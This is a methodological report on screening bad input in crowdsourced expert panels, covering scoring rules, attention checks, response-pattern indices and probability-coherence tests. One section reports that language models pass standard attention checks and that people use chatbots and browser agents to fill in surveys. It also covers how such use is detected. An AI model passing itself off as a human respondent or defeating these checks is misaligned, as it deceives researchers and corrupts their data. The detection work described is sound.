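# Detecting careless, strategic and adversarial contributors in crowdsourced expert elicitation

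## Expert panels and the kinds of bad input they receive

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities, estimates or ratings from people who know a subject. Organisations use it when they lack measurements. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, mention a typical case in which clinicians estimated how long patients with a blood cancer would survive after a new cell therapy, with only a shorter study as evidence. Crowdsourced expert elicitation puts questions to many experts, mostly online, and combines their answers into a single figure called the aggregate. Some answers will be bad, but any one answer from an expert who knows something the others don't can look just like an answer from an expert who wasn't paying attention.

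The older arrangement is a small workshop. In the Sheffield elicitation framework, one of the protocols that Soares and colleagues review, an experienced facilitator questions each expert alone, then brings the experts together, asks why their figures differ and tries to lead them to a shared answer. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a faster version, in which experts estimated the chance that a criminal could write malware with an AI model's help. The organisers split the experts into two groups, because groups of more than five tend to waste some members' opinions. For each of five hacking exercises, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write a probability and a short reason, five minutes to discuss it with a moderator, and two and a half minutes to revise. Anyone who has skipped the reading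 will probably reveal it during the discussion.

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a crowdsourced panel, run by two economists from Berkeley and Toronto, that asks researchers to predict the results of social science studies. According to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members earn $200 for completing 80% of the surveys in a six-month term, and after a year the more accurate half get a further $300, so most of the money rewards completion rather than accuracy. The platform's *Consent* form says that surveys are online and take 5 to 20 minutes, and promises that publications will not name anyone. The organisers do try to establish who members are, by looking for duplicate accounts and sometimes auditing whether a user is a researcher. They also withhold pay from people who do not engage "substantively". They make all these checks remotely, and some of them only after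 the answers have come in.

Panels become harder to supervise as they grow. Distance alone isn't the problem, since a facilitator can run a workshop by video. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed an online survey that took eight hours on average. Watching that many people for that long is impractical. The researchers checked that respondents belonged to the intended professions and kept 121.

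Money can also attract people with no expertise. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) offered paid interviews to people who waste the time of tech-support scammers, and had to screen 146 applicants. It advertised the study as one about baiting scammers in general, so that applicants could not tailor their claims to the real topic. It also rejected three applicants who claimed expertise in every kind of scam on the form, reasoning that real experts have specific skills.

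### Three formats

The simplest format is the probability forecast, a single number for the chance that something will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts who answer monthly surveys about AI. In 2025 they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The same panel later estimated the chances of harmful events, including a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

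Experts use quantile estimates to forecast amounts. An expert names a value that the true amount has a 10% chance of falling below, then does the same for 50% and 90%, so the answer also shows how uncertain the expert is. Karger and colleagues asked for annual US economic growth over 2025–2029 if AI were to advance rapidly. The economists' median answers for the three quantiles were 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%, respectively.

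With ordinal ratings, experts choose among ordered categories. V-Dem, which measures democracy worldwide, typically has five experts rate each country in each year on questions such as how far the legislature investigates the executive in practice.

The response format limits how unusual an answer can look. Two answers on a five-step scale can be at most four steps apart, whereas a growth forecast has no fixed upper limit.

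### Who sends in a bad answer, and who only seems to

A careless contributor pays too little attention for their answers to reflect what they believe. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, put the usual rate in research samples at 8% to 12%, although published estimates run from 3% to 46% depending on the sample and the test. Rates are higher in long questionnaires and unsupervised online work. In their own study, 1,112 Turkish students filled in a paper questionnaire in class, with a research assistant in the room, and 126 of them did not follow an instruction to tick "Neutral". Students rating their own attitudes are a poor guide to experts, who in Murphy and colleagues' panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. But experts' attention probably also varies within a sitting, so the same expert may answer question 3 carefully and question 30 carelessly.

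The figures are much higher in paid crowd work. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 online workers 20 cents each for a survey and found that 432 failed at least one of two simple checks. They had deliberately left some of the platform's quality controls off, so the 43% failure rate reflects weaker screening than the platform can provide. They called these workers untrustworthy but noted that they were not necessarily malicious. In the earlier work they drew on, "malicious" covered both workers who sabotage a task and workers who rush through it for the money. These are different problems, because workers who rush do not care what the result is.

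Strategic contributors report something other than their belief because they stand to gain from it, whether the gain is a prize, a reputation or a policy they favour. Soares and colleagues use a wider term, motivational bias, for any distortion that comes from being invested in an outcome. This includes wishful thinking, in which an expert overestimates the chance of a good result and sincerely believes the estimate. A wishful expert isn't strategic, but may give the same number as someone who is.

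An adversarial contributor submits false answers to corrupt the group's result. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives the example of five judges scoring an athlete. Some of the judges have taken bribes, and there is no way to know whether the briber wants the score raised or lowered. In the paper's model, the adversaries know the true answer, see what everyone else has reported and can collude. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and few real saboteurs will have all these advantages.

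Some experts are honest but know little about the question. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) treats skill and intention as separate quantities. An honest worker's chance of solving a task rises with the gap between the worker's skill and the task's difficulty. An honest worker whose skill falls far short of even the easiest task ends up guessing and, with K options, is right about one time in K, the same as a careless worker who clicks at random. The paper also describes a skilled but evasive adversary who answers easier tasks correctly and gives wrong answers only above some level of difficulty, so easy test questions will not catch this person.

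Honest experts can also misread questions. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many participants had misunderstood it, whereas in a workshop someone would have asked what it meant.

The informed minority are the few contributors whose answers differ from the majority's because they know something relevant. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a contributor's input is bad. Across the questions where Murphy and colleagues let experts express uncertainty, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty made up the rest. An extreme answer doesn't imply inattention either. Ertuna and colleagues removed seven students whose total scores were more than four standard deviations from the average, and all seven had followed the instruction to tick "Neutral".

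| Contributor | Pattern over many answers |
|---|---|
| Careless | Noise, or the same convenient answer again and again |
| Strategic | A tilt towards an interest, on the questions that touch it |
| Adversarial | A shift in a chosen direction, often coordinated with others |
| Honest but uninformed | Large errors with no consistent direction, or a safe middle figure |
| Informed minority | A stable departure from the majority, with reasons behind it |

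These tendencies have exceptions. A saboteur may act alone, and careless contributors who all choose the midpoint of a scale can appear coordinated.

### Combining answers and scoring them

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so one extreme answer can shift it a lot. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted (or the average of the middle two if the number is even), so an extreme answer moves it no further than a mild one on the same side. Karger and colleagues report medians for their economic forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also mostly report medians, but they use means when experts divide 100% among several scenarios, because the means add up to 100% and the medians may not.

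Organisers score a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Some researchers double the figure. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses the doubled version, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

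The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they truly believe. Take an expert who believes the chance is 40%. Reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If the same expert goes along with colleagues and says 5%, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.9025 + 0.6 × 0.0025 = 0.3625, which is a good deal worse. In general, for a belief *p* and a report *r*, the expected score is

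*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* = *p*.

Murphy and colleagues tie their experts' rewards to proper scoring rules because, they argue, forecasters have no incentive to be accurate if their pay does not depend on the quality of their forecasts. This method works on people who care about the reward, but a saboteur will forgo it, and a strategic expert will weigh it against the gain from a false answer. The form of the payment also matters. A bonus for finishing in the top half, like the Social Science Prediction Platform's, rewards rank, so a forecaster who has fallen behind may improve the odds of winning it by exaggerating.

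### Twenty experts and one question

Suppose twenty experts estimate the probability of some event. Fourteen are careful and say 5%. Two have information the fourteen lack and say 40%. Two are careless and leave the slider in the middle, at 50%. The last two are saboteurs who want to play down the danger, and they say 0%. The organisers see only the twenty numbers, not which group each expert belongs to.

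| Contributors | Answer | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 careful | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 informed | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 careless | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 saboteurs | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The mean is 12.5% and the median 5%. The careless pair distorted the mean more than the saboteurs did, even though only the saboteurs meant to do harm. If the careless pair had said 5%, like most of the others, the mean would have been 8%. If the saboteurs had said 5%, it would have been 13%, so they moved it by only half a percentage point, because there is little room below 5%. The median is protected from both pairs, but it is equally unaffected by the informed pair, so the organisers lose the most valuable knowledge on the panel.

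An obvious remedy, dropping every answer above 30%, removes four people, both careless and informed, but keeps the saboteurs, whose answers are only five points from the majority's. The mean of the remaining answers is about 4.4%, below the 5% that most of the panel gave. A stricter rule that drops every answer more than four points from the median also removes the saboteurs, and leaves fourteen people saying 5%.

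Such a rule would be fairer if it only flagged answers for closer examination before anyone decided whether to remove them. Two of the four flags would then be false positives, falling on careful and honest contributors. But the answers alone would give a reviewer little to examine, since there is no way to tell from the numbers that 40 is better founded than 50. Even the outcome would not settle the matter, because on this one question the careless pair will score best if the event happens and the saboteurs will score best if it doesn't.

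A method therefore cannot tell these people apart using only a single answer. It needs information besides the number, such as how long the expert took to answer, the same expert's answers to other questions, or what the expert stands to gain.

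## Attention checks, response patterns and signs of AI-written answers

Organisers can check whether experts were paying attention by planting a question that any attentive reader should answer in a particular way, or by looking for odd patterns in the answers already collected. Suppose a check caught the two experts out of twenty who left the slider at 50%. Removing them would lower the panel's mean from 12.5% to 8.3% and keep the two informed experts. It would also keep the two saboteurs, because they read every question carefully.

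### Questions that test attention

An instructed-response item specifies which answer to select. Kung et al. (2018) give the example "please select four for this item", on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who clicks at random has a one in five chance of passing one such item and a one in 25 chance of passing two.

A bogus item has only one plausible answer, as with the well-known statement "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether they had ever suffered a fatal heart attack, and 5.8% said yes. In the same study, 11.9% claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", which isn't a word. These items catch people who agree with everything but not people who say no to everything, so researchers also include statements that nearly everyone should accept. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking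 sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open database of over 660 items of both types, including scales with items meant to be inconspicuous.

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the hidden-instruction check in 2009. Participants saw a block of text, a question about which sports they played and a list of sports. The text told them to ignore the list and click on the page's title instead, so anyone who ticked a sport had skipped the text.

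According to *The science of attention checks*, a guide from the survey company SurveyEngine, Hauser and Schwarz found in 2015 that people who encounter a hidden instruction may suspect further tricks and reason more systematically afterwards. The effect is small for ordinary survey questions and larger for complex reasoning tasks. Estimating a probability is probably closer to a complex reasoning task, so a hidden instruction could change the judgements it is supposed to protect.

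Comprehension questions test whether someone understood the material. If a forecast concerns an event "by the end of 2040", the organisers might ask whether an event in March 2041 would count. GuidedTrack's *How to check for participant comprehension and attention*, a manual for survey software, recommends making the wrong options sound reasonable, and accepts two answers where a scenario has two valid readings. It also suggests counting errors and excluding people only after, say, two wrong answers in a row. Comprehension questions can catch misreadings by honest experts, which the other checks mostly miss.

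Failure rates depend heavily on which attention check is used. Morning Consult's *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys* put many checks into one survey and let everyone finish regardless of how they did. Failure rates ranged from less than 1% to well over 50%, and checks that compared a person's answers for consistency tended to have low rates. Readers therefore learn little about a contributor from a failed check unless they know which check it was. SurveyEngine recommends spreading several checks through a survey and treating the total as a scale, which also suits experts whose attention fades towards the end.

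### Patterns in the answers

Organisers who included no attention checks can still compute several indices of inattention afterwards, the simplest being response time. Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but Rettig and Blom (2024) note that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive from inattentive people.

One way to choose a cutoff for response speed is to find the speed at which answers stop being consistent with each other. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* asked students in short questionnaires to rate how anxious and how relaxed they felt, and these ratings should be negatively correlated. In questionnaires completed at one second per item or faster, the correlation was only −0.04. Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were that fast, and the median was 3.9 seconds per item.

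A response-time cutoff like this catches only the most blatant cases. It also works poorly for forecasting, because an economist who has studied growth for twenty years may need only a few seconds to give a considered answer. Someone who leaves the survey open while away will record a long response time, however little thought they give the questions.

The longest run is the largest number of identical answers in a row. For the ratings 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 5, it is four. A long run suggests that someone clicked straight down a column, although it can be honest. A V-Dem expert rating ten institutions in a well-run democracy might reasonably give them all the top score. Long runs are more suspicious when some questions are reverse-worded, so that nobody could sincerely agree with all of them.

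People can also avoid long runs with very little effort. Kay (2025) describes respondents who switch between "Agree" and "Strongly agree", apparently to avoid looking careless. They will agree both that they talk a lot and that they rarely talk, so pairs of opposite statements can expose them. *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research* models how likely each answer is to follow the one before it, which can detect repeating patterns as well as plain repetition. For example, the answers 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 have a longest run of one, the lowest possible, but the next answer is easy to predict.

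Even-odd consistency measures whether a person answers similar questions in similar ways. It needs a questionnaire with several scales, each with many items on one subject. For each scale, the researcher takes one average of the person's answers to the even-numbered items and another for the odd-numbered items. The index is the correlation between the two sets of averages across the scales. Suppose someone's even averages on four scales are 4.5, 2, 3.5 and 1.5, and the odd averages are 4, 2.5, 4 and 1. The correlation is 0.92, which suggests that the person read the items. For someone who clicked at random, the correlation would be close to zero over many scales.

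The result depends partly on how the items are split into halves. *A comparison of conventional and resampled personal reliability in detecting careless responding* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) therefore also examines a version that repeats the calculation over different splits. Neither version is much use for a typical forecasting survey, which asks about each event once. Forecasters' probabilities have to be consistent with each other in other ways, which organisers can test separately.

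Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a person's whole set of answers is compared with everyone else's. If **x** is the list of one person's answers, **m** the list of average answers and **S** the covariance matrix (a table of how much each answer varies and how the answers vary together), the squared distance is

*D*² = (**x** − **m**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **m**).

The covariance matrix makes the distance reflect how unusual a combination of answers is. Suppose experts forecast economic growth and productivity growth, and their answers have a correlation of 0.8. One expert is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, which gives a squared distance of 2.5. Another is 1.5 above on economic growth and 1.5 below on productivity growth. The second expert's individual answers are no more extreme than the first's, but the squared distance is 22.5 because hardly anyone else combines such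 a high forecast for economic growth with such a low one for productivity growth.

An expert with a high Mahalanobis distance may have clicked at random, or may have an unusual theory of where growth will come from. This makes Mahalanobis distance the most likely of these indices to wrongly flag an informed minority. The longest run and even-odd consistency use only the person's own answers, so they don't penalize disagreement with others. Mahalanobis distance also misses people who always choose the middle of the scale if the average answer is near the middle too. It can't be used for V-Dem's five experts per country, because the covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more respondents than questions.

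### How many people are careless

Meade and Craig compared many of these methods in *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (2012). They gave undergraduates a long online survey for course credit and examined items designed to detect carelessness, consistency indices, outlier analysis, response times and the students' own reports of their effort. They classed about 10% to 12% of the students as careless. Some had answered more or less at random and others in regular patterns, and different indices caught the two groups. In a second study, they simulated random answers so they would know which were careless, and found that how well each index worked depended heavily on the kind of data.

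More recent figures are similar. In a 2026 article from the Association for Psychological Science, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Munich researcher Justin Sulik put the junk share of online data at 5% to 10%, depending on the platform. He was responding to a paper in which Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses they collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, came from real people.

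*The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) sets out how Webb and Tangney reached such a low number. They started with 529 respondents and lost 193 who were ineligible, 136 who did badly on a quiz about the consent form and 60 who didn't finish. Attention checks removed only 16 and response time another 47, and odd answers to open questions accounted for most of the rest. If the criteria were applied in that order, 140 people faced the attention checks and 11% failed, which is close to what Meade and Craig found among students. The 136 who failed the consent quiz are more likely to be people who hadn't read the form than bots.

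### Why rare events suffer most

Careless answers distort a survey's estimate most when the true rate is very low. Suppose 1,000 people report whether they have done something that 0.5% of people have done, and 40 of them answer carelessly, saying yes half the time. The 960 careful people give about five yeses and the careless ones give about 20, so the estimated rate is about 2.5%, five times the true rate, and about four in five of the yeses are false. If the true rate were 50%, the same 40 people would not bias the estimate.

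In general, if a share *c* of respondents is careless and says yes with probability *y*, a true rate *p* will appear as

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cy*,

which differs from the truth by *c*(*y* − *p*). The error in percentage points is never larger than the careless share, which sounds reassuring until *p* is tiny.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. If 96% of a panel put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.5% and the other 4% leave the slider at 50%, the mean is again about 2.5%. The median would stay at 0.5%, but it would also stay there if a few experts gave higher estimates for good reasons.

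In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported an online survey in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection. The survey also found that 4% reported doing so with household cleaner and 4% with soapy water. Taken literally, these figures would mean that millions of Americans had swallowed or gargled cleaning products.

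Litman and colleagues repeated the survey that summer with the same wording and the same panel provider, in samples of 600 and 688 people. They got 4% for all three products in both samples. They had also added bogus items and a word-matching test, in which respondents picked the word most closely related to a given one. In the first sample, 23% failed at least one check. Of those who failed, 37.9% said they had drunk or gargled at least one of the products, compared with 1.3% of those who passed.

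In the second sample, 12 of the 473 respondents who had passed the earlier checks reported ingesting a product. The researchers also asked whether they had really done so or had ticked the box by mistake. Only three confirmed it, and two of these said it had been unintentional. The third claimed to be 20 years old, to have four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

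Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents made all of the reports, which is slightly too strong. In the second sample, they counted anyone who did not confirm their answer as a problematic respondent, so the result of zero partly follows from the definition. The 1.3% in the first sample, about six people, never got a follow-up question. Litman also co-founded CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening survey respondents. Still, the figure drops from 4% to about 1% after a few trick questions and to zero after a follow-up, so it is very poor evidence that people were drinking bleach.

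The careless respondents distorted the link between dangerous cleaning and health symptoms as well as the percentages. In the first sample, dangerous cleaning explained 27.2% of the variation in the number of symptoms reported by people who failed a check, compared with 3.5% for those who passed. People who say yes to everything will report both dangerous cleaning and symptoms, so a researcher who did not screen them out would find a mostly spurious link.

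Some such answers come from respondents who are paying attention. Litman and colleagues describe a large US study of adolescents in which 253 said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met them in person could confirm only two. Teenagers who made up the claim for fun had probably read the question carefully, so an instructed-response item would not catch them.

### Checks on professional experts

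Bogus items only work if every attentive person gives the expected answer. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm Paid Biweekly, Just Not by Leprechauns*, tested this by having people in two samples talk through their answers aloud. Some gave a valid justification for an answer that the check would count as wrong. For example, someone who is paid every two weeks may decide that "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" is half true. Such answers were occasional and much more common on some items than others. Items developed specifically as checks tended to work better than items borrowed or made up on the spot.

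Experts may be especially good at finding exceptions in attention checks because they spend their careers looking for flaws in definitions. A cardiologist, for example, could reasonably wonder whether a "fatal" heart attack includes one from which doctors revived the patient.

There is very little evidence on how professional experts react to these checks. The main tests involved students, paid online workers and the general public, so they don't show how many experts would take offence or drop out. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists, treats careless answering as a threat to data quality across many areas of working life, so professionals can't be assumed to answer attentively. But employees who fill in an assessment have different motives from experts who agreed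 to make forecasts in their own field, and a failure rate from one group shouldn't be applied to the other.

Experts quitting over attention checks could easily harm a panel more than carelessness does. In a panel of 120 where 5% are careless, a perfect set of checks would catch six people. If the checks annoyed one member in ten enough to quit, the panel would lose twelve, most of them careful. Nobody seems to know whether the real rate is one in ten or one in a thousand, so organisers should at least record how many experts leave at the page where a check appears.

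They can also use checks that have an obvious purpose. A comprehension question about the deadline helps an expert answer properly, and few people will find it insulting. Litman and colleagues' follow-up question adapts well too. After an expert enters 0.5%, the survey could display "This means a 1 in 200 chance. Is that right?" This would catch someone who meant 5% or someone who wasn't paying attention.

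### Signs of AI-written answers

Organisers often ask experts to explain their forecasts. A sensible explanation used to be decent evidence that the expert had thought about the question, but it is weaker evidence now that a chatbot can write one in seconds. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an AI system passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

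This shows that AI can pass the checks, but not how many survey respondents use it. Litman and Sulik both told the Association for Psychological Science that careless or fraudulent people were still the bigger problem. Litman's team had shown users of Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The users gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, in 96% of cases. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people who spoke little or no English and were filling in surveys for money.

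The same article mentions a 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which about 2% of verified humans failed tests for AI, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific (a platform that mainly serves academic researchers), 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If about 2% of real people fail anyway, roughly 4 of Prolific's 6 percentage points must have another cause. Some AI may also pass the tests and go uncounted.

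In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied what people do while they fill in a survey. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy, including some open-ended ones. The web page recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, timing, tab switches and anything people copied or pasted, and the consent form told them so. All the participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so a high rating was evidently a weak filter.

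Copying and pasting was the most useful signal. A single instance meant little, because 30.7% of respondents copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied a passage of the survey and also pasted in text from outside, with a minimum length of ten words. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for each open question or who admitted using AI when asked at the end of the survey. By these criteria, 8% of respondents to the basic survey on Prolific had probably used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

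Other signals were weaker. People suspected of using AI switched tabs more often, but many other people also switched often. The suspected AI users clicked the mouse about as much as everyone else. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum response time would therefore have missed most of them.

Two people who read the answers were fairly good at spotting AI use. Of the respondents they suspected, 80% had also triggered the copy-paste or self-report criteria, but they did not suspect 11 people whom those criteria had flagged. Simple open questions also helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other respondents. When asked for the shape of a red ball, the suspected users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical",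 while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle".

Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suggest that people used AI for the writing but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. If so, conventional checks can still catch many people who use AI to save effort, at least until they have AI complete the whole survey.

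Xu and Malkin also tried three changes to the survey, each with about 50 people. To discourage AI use, they asked one group not to use it and disabled copying and pasting for another. They gave a third group a longer survey, which they thought might encourage AI use.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, 5 minutes | Prolific | 8% |
| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 2% |
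| Request not to use AI | Prolific | 0% |
| Basic, 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | at least 27.5% |

The longer survey did not lead more people to use AI, but it took only ten minutes. The request not to use AI may have worked, but the fall from 8% to zero is a difference of four people and could be due to chance. Because the numbers are so small, the 8% is also compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%.

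Disabling copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use but made the data worse in another way, with 29.4% of respondents giving useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. The 27.5% estimate of AI use is also rougher than the others, because Xu and Malkin could no longer rely on pasting and had to judge each response separately. Keystroke records remained useful. They were missing for 13.7% of respondents, which suggests that some people had interfered with the page's recording.

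In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three commercial AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser on their own. Asking for answers without AI clearly reduced completions by two of them. Anthropic's Claude completed the basic survey in 17 of 30 attempts but refused all 30 times when the survey included this request. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completions to 7, and Google's Gemini never completed any version. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey that asked whether they were AI, they nearly always identified themselves as AI. Newer agents may behave differently, but both the request and the question are easy to include.

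Xu and Malkin could not verify who had used AI, so none of these rates measures actual AI use. The signals they compared often agreed, but they could not calculate how many flags were false positives. Their definition also includes people who wrote their own answer and used a chatbot to correct the grammar.

False positives from copy-paste criteria matter more for experts than for people earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey. An expert may draft a long explanation in a word processor and paste it in, or copy a question into a search engine to find the latest figures. Someone writing in a second language may want help with the English. All of them could be flagged even though the forecast is entirely their own. On an expert panel, a flag is a reason to ask how the person arrived at the number, and organizers should consider how many flagged people turn out to be honest when deciding what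 to do next.

### Knowing who the experts are

Unlike most large opinion polls, expert panels can choose their members by name. The organisers can start from a list of authors, conference speakers or staff at relevant institutions and write to each person at a work address. This takes more work than advertising for paid participants, but it prevents strangers from simply signing up and makes it harder for one person to hold several accounts. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of the basic Mechanical Turk sample had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific sample.

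If a panel does recruit openly, a short video call can confirm that an applicant is real and knows the subject. This worked for Litman's team with suspicious survey accounts, and a five-minute call adds little to a survey that takes an expert several hours. The organisers could ask about something specific in the applicant's published work, which an impostor would struggle to discuss.

Organisers can verify members without publishing their names by keeping the membership list apart from the forecasts and releasing only anonymous answers. Being identifiable may also make people more careful, which is why Meade and Craig recommended identified rather than anonymous responses. But experts whose employers or colleagues might see their forecasts have more reason to say what those people want to hear.

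An identity check confirms who received the survey but not who wrote the answers, since a verified expert can still paste the questions into a chatbot. To find out whether a forecast is the expert's own, the organisers would have to discuss it with them, as a facilitator does in a workshop. They could do this with a random sample of members, plus anyone whose answers were flagged.

### Accurate answers that repeat one another

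Experts who submit an AI model's forecasts as their own can make the group's average less accurate, even if the model forecasts as well as the average expert. Averaging improves accuracy only because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If thirty experts ask the same model, they will make much the same mistakes, and averaging will do little to reduce them.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent answers. Let each of *n* answers have an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two answers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum is then *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ², and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

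(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *m* independent answers the variance of the mean would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 30 answers and *r* = 0.5, *m* is 30/15.5, so the answers count as about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to fewer than eight. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million answers count as only about two.

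Human experts are not independent either, since they read the same papers and talk to one another. AI probably makes them less independent. Xu and Malkin measured how similar in meaning the answers to an open question were, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Suspected AI answers averaged 0.535 with each other, and the rest averaged 0.347. These figures describe texts rather than errors in forecasts, so they cannot be used as *r* in the formula, but they are consistent with AI reducing independence.

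Even a minority of copied answers can make a panel's average much less precise. Suppose 20 of 30 experts work independently and the other 10 all submit the same model's forecast. If all the forecasts are equally accurate on average, with error variance σ², the variance of the mean is (20 + 10²)σ²/30². The panel's mean is then only as precise as that of 7.5 independent experts. If the organisers kept just one of the ten identical forecasts, the mean would be as precise as that of 21.

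In practice the ten forecasts would differ a little, because people word their questions differently and adjust the AI's replies. The organisers would then see a cluster of respectable answers, which looks like agreement among experts. Asking contributors which AI tools they used, and whether they made their own estimate first, would help show how many independent opinions the cluster contains.

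## Checking whether an expert's answers fit together

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a recession next year at 30%, and later in the same survey puts the chance of avoiding one at 80%. At least one of these answers is wrong, and the organisers can tell without waiting a year for the outcome. An expert's answers are coherent if, taken together, they follow the rules of probability. Organisers can test coherence without trick questions and without comparing the expert with anyone else, so someone with unusual views can pass as easily as someone who agrees with the majority. They do have to plan for the test by including at least two related questions in the survey.

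### Four tests

The recession forecaster broke the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another rule is that an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, a war between two particular countries can't be more likely than a war anywhere, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040.

Another test uses conditional forecasts, which say how likely something is if something else happens. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress in AI. The expert puts the chance of unemployment passing 10% at 30% if progress is rapid and at 5% if it isn't. The overall chance must then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. In general, for scenarios *s* that cover every possibility without overlapping,

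P(*X*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*X* given *s*).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it must lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. An overall forecast of 40% would therefore be incoherent here, no matter how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is.

Organisers can also ask the same question twice and check whether the answers are similar. The rules of probability don't require similar answers, because people may change their minds for good reasons. But if an expert says 20% in the morning and 45% in the afternoon, and nothing relevant has happened in between, organisers can't rely much on either number.

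### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Nearly everyone's probabilities are slightly incoherent, if only because people round them, so organisers need to know how large a contradiction is. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution over all the possible outcomes could produce every one of them. They measure incoherence by how far the expert's answers are from the nearest coherent set. With ordinary straight-line distance, answers *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ and nearest coherent answers *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, this is

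*d* = √((*q*₁ − *p*₁)² + … + (*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²).

Suppose three candidates are standing in an election and exactly one will win. An expert gives them chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting a third of the excess from each answer gives the nearest coherent set, 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233. Each answer moves by 0.0667, so the distance is √(3 × 0.0667²), or about 0.115.

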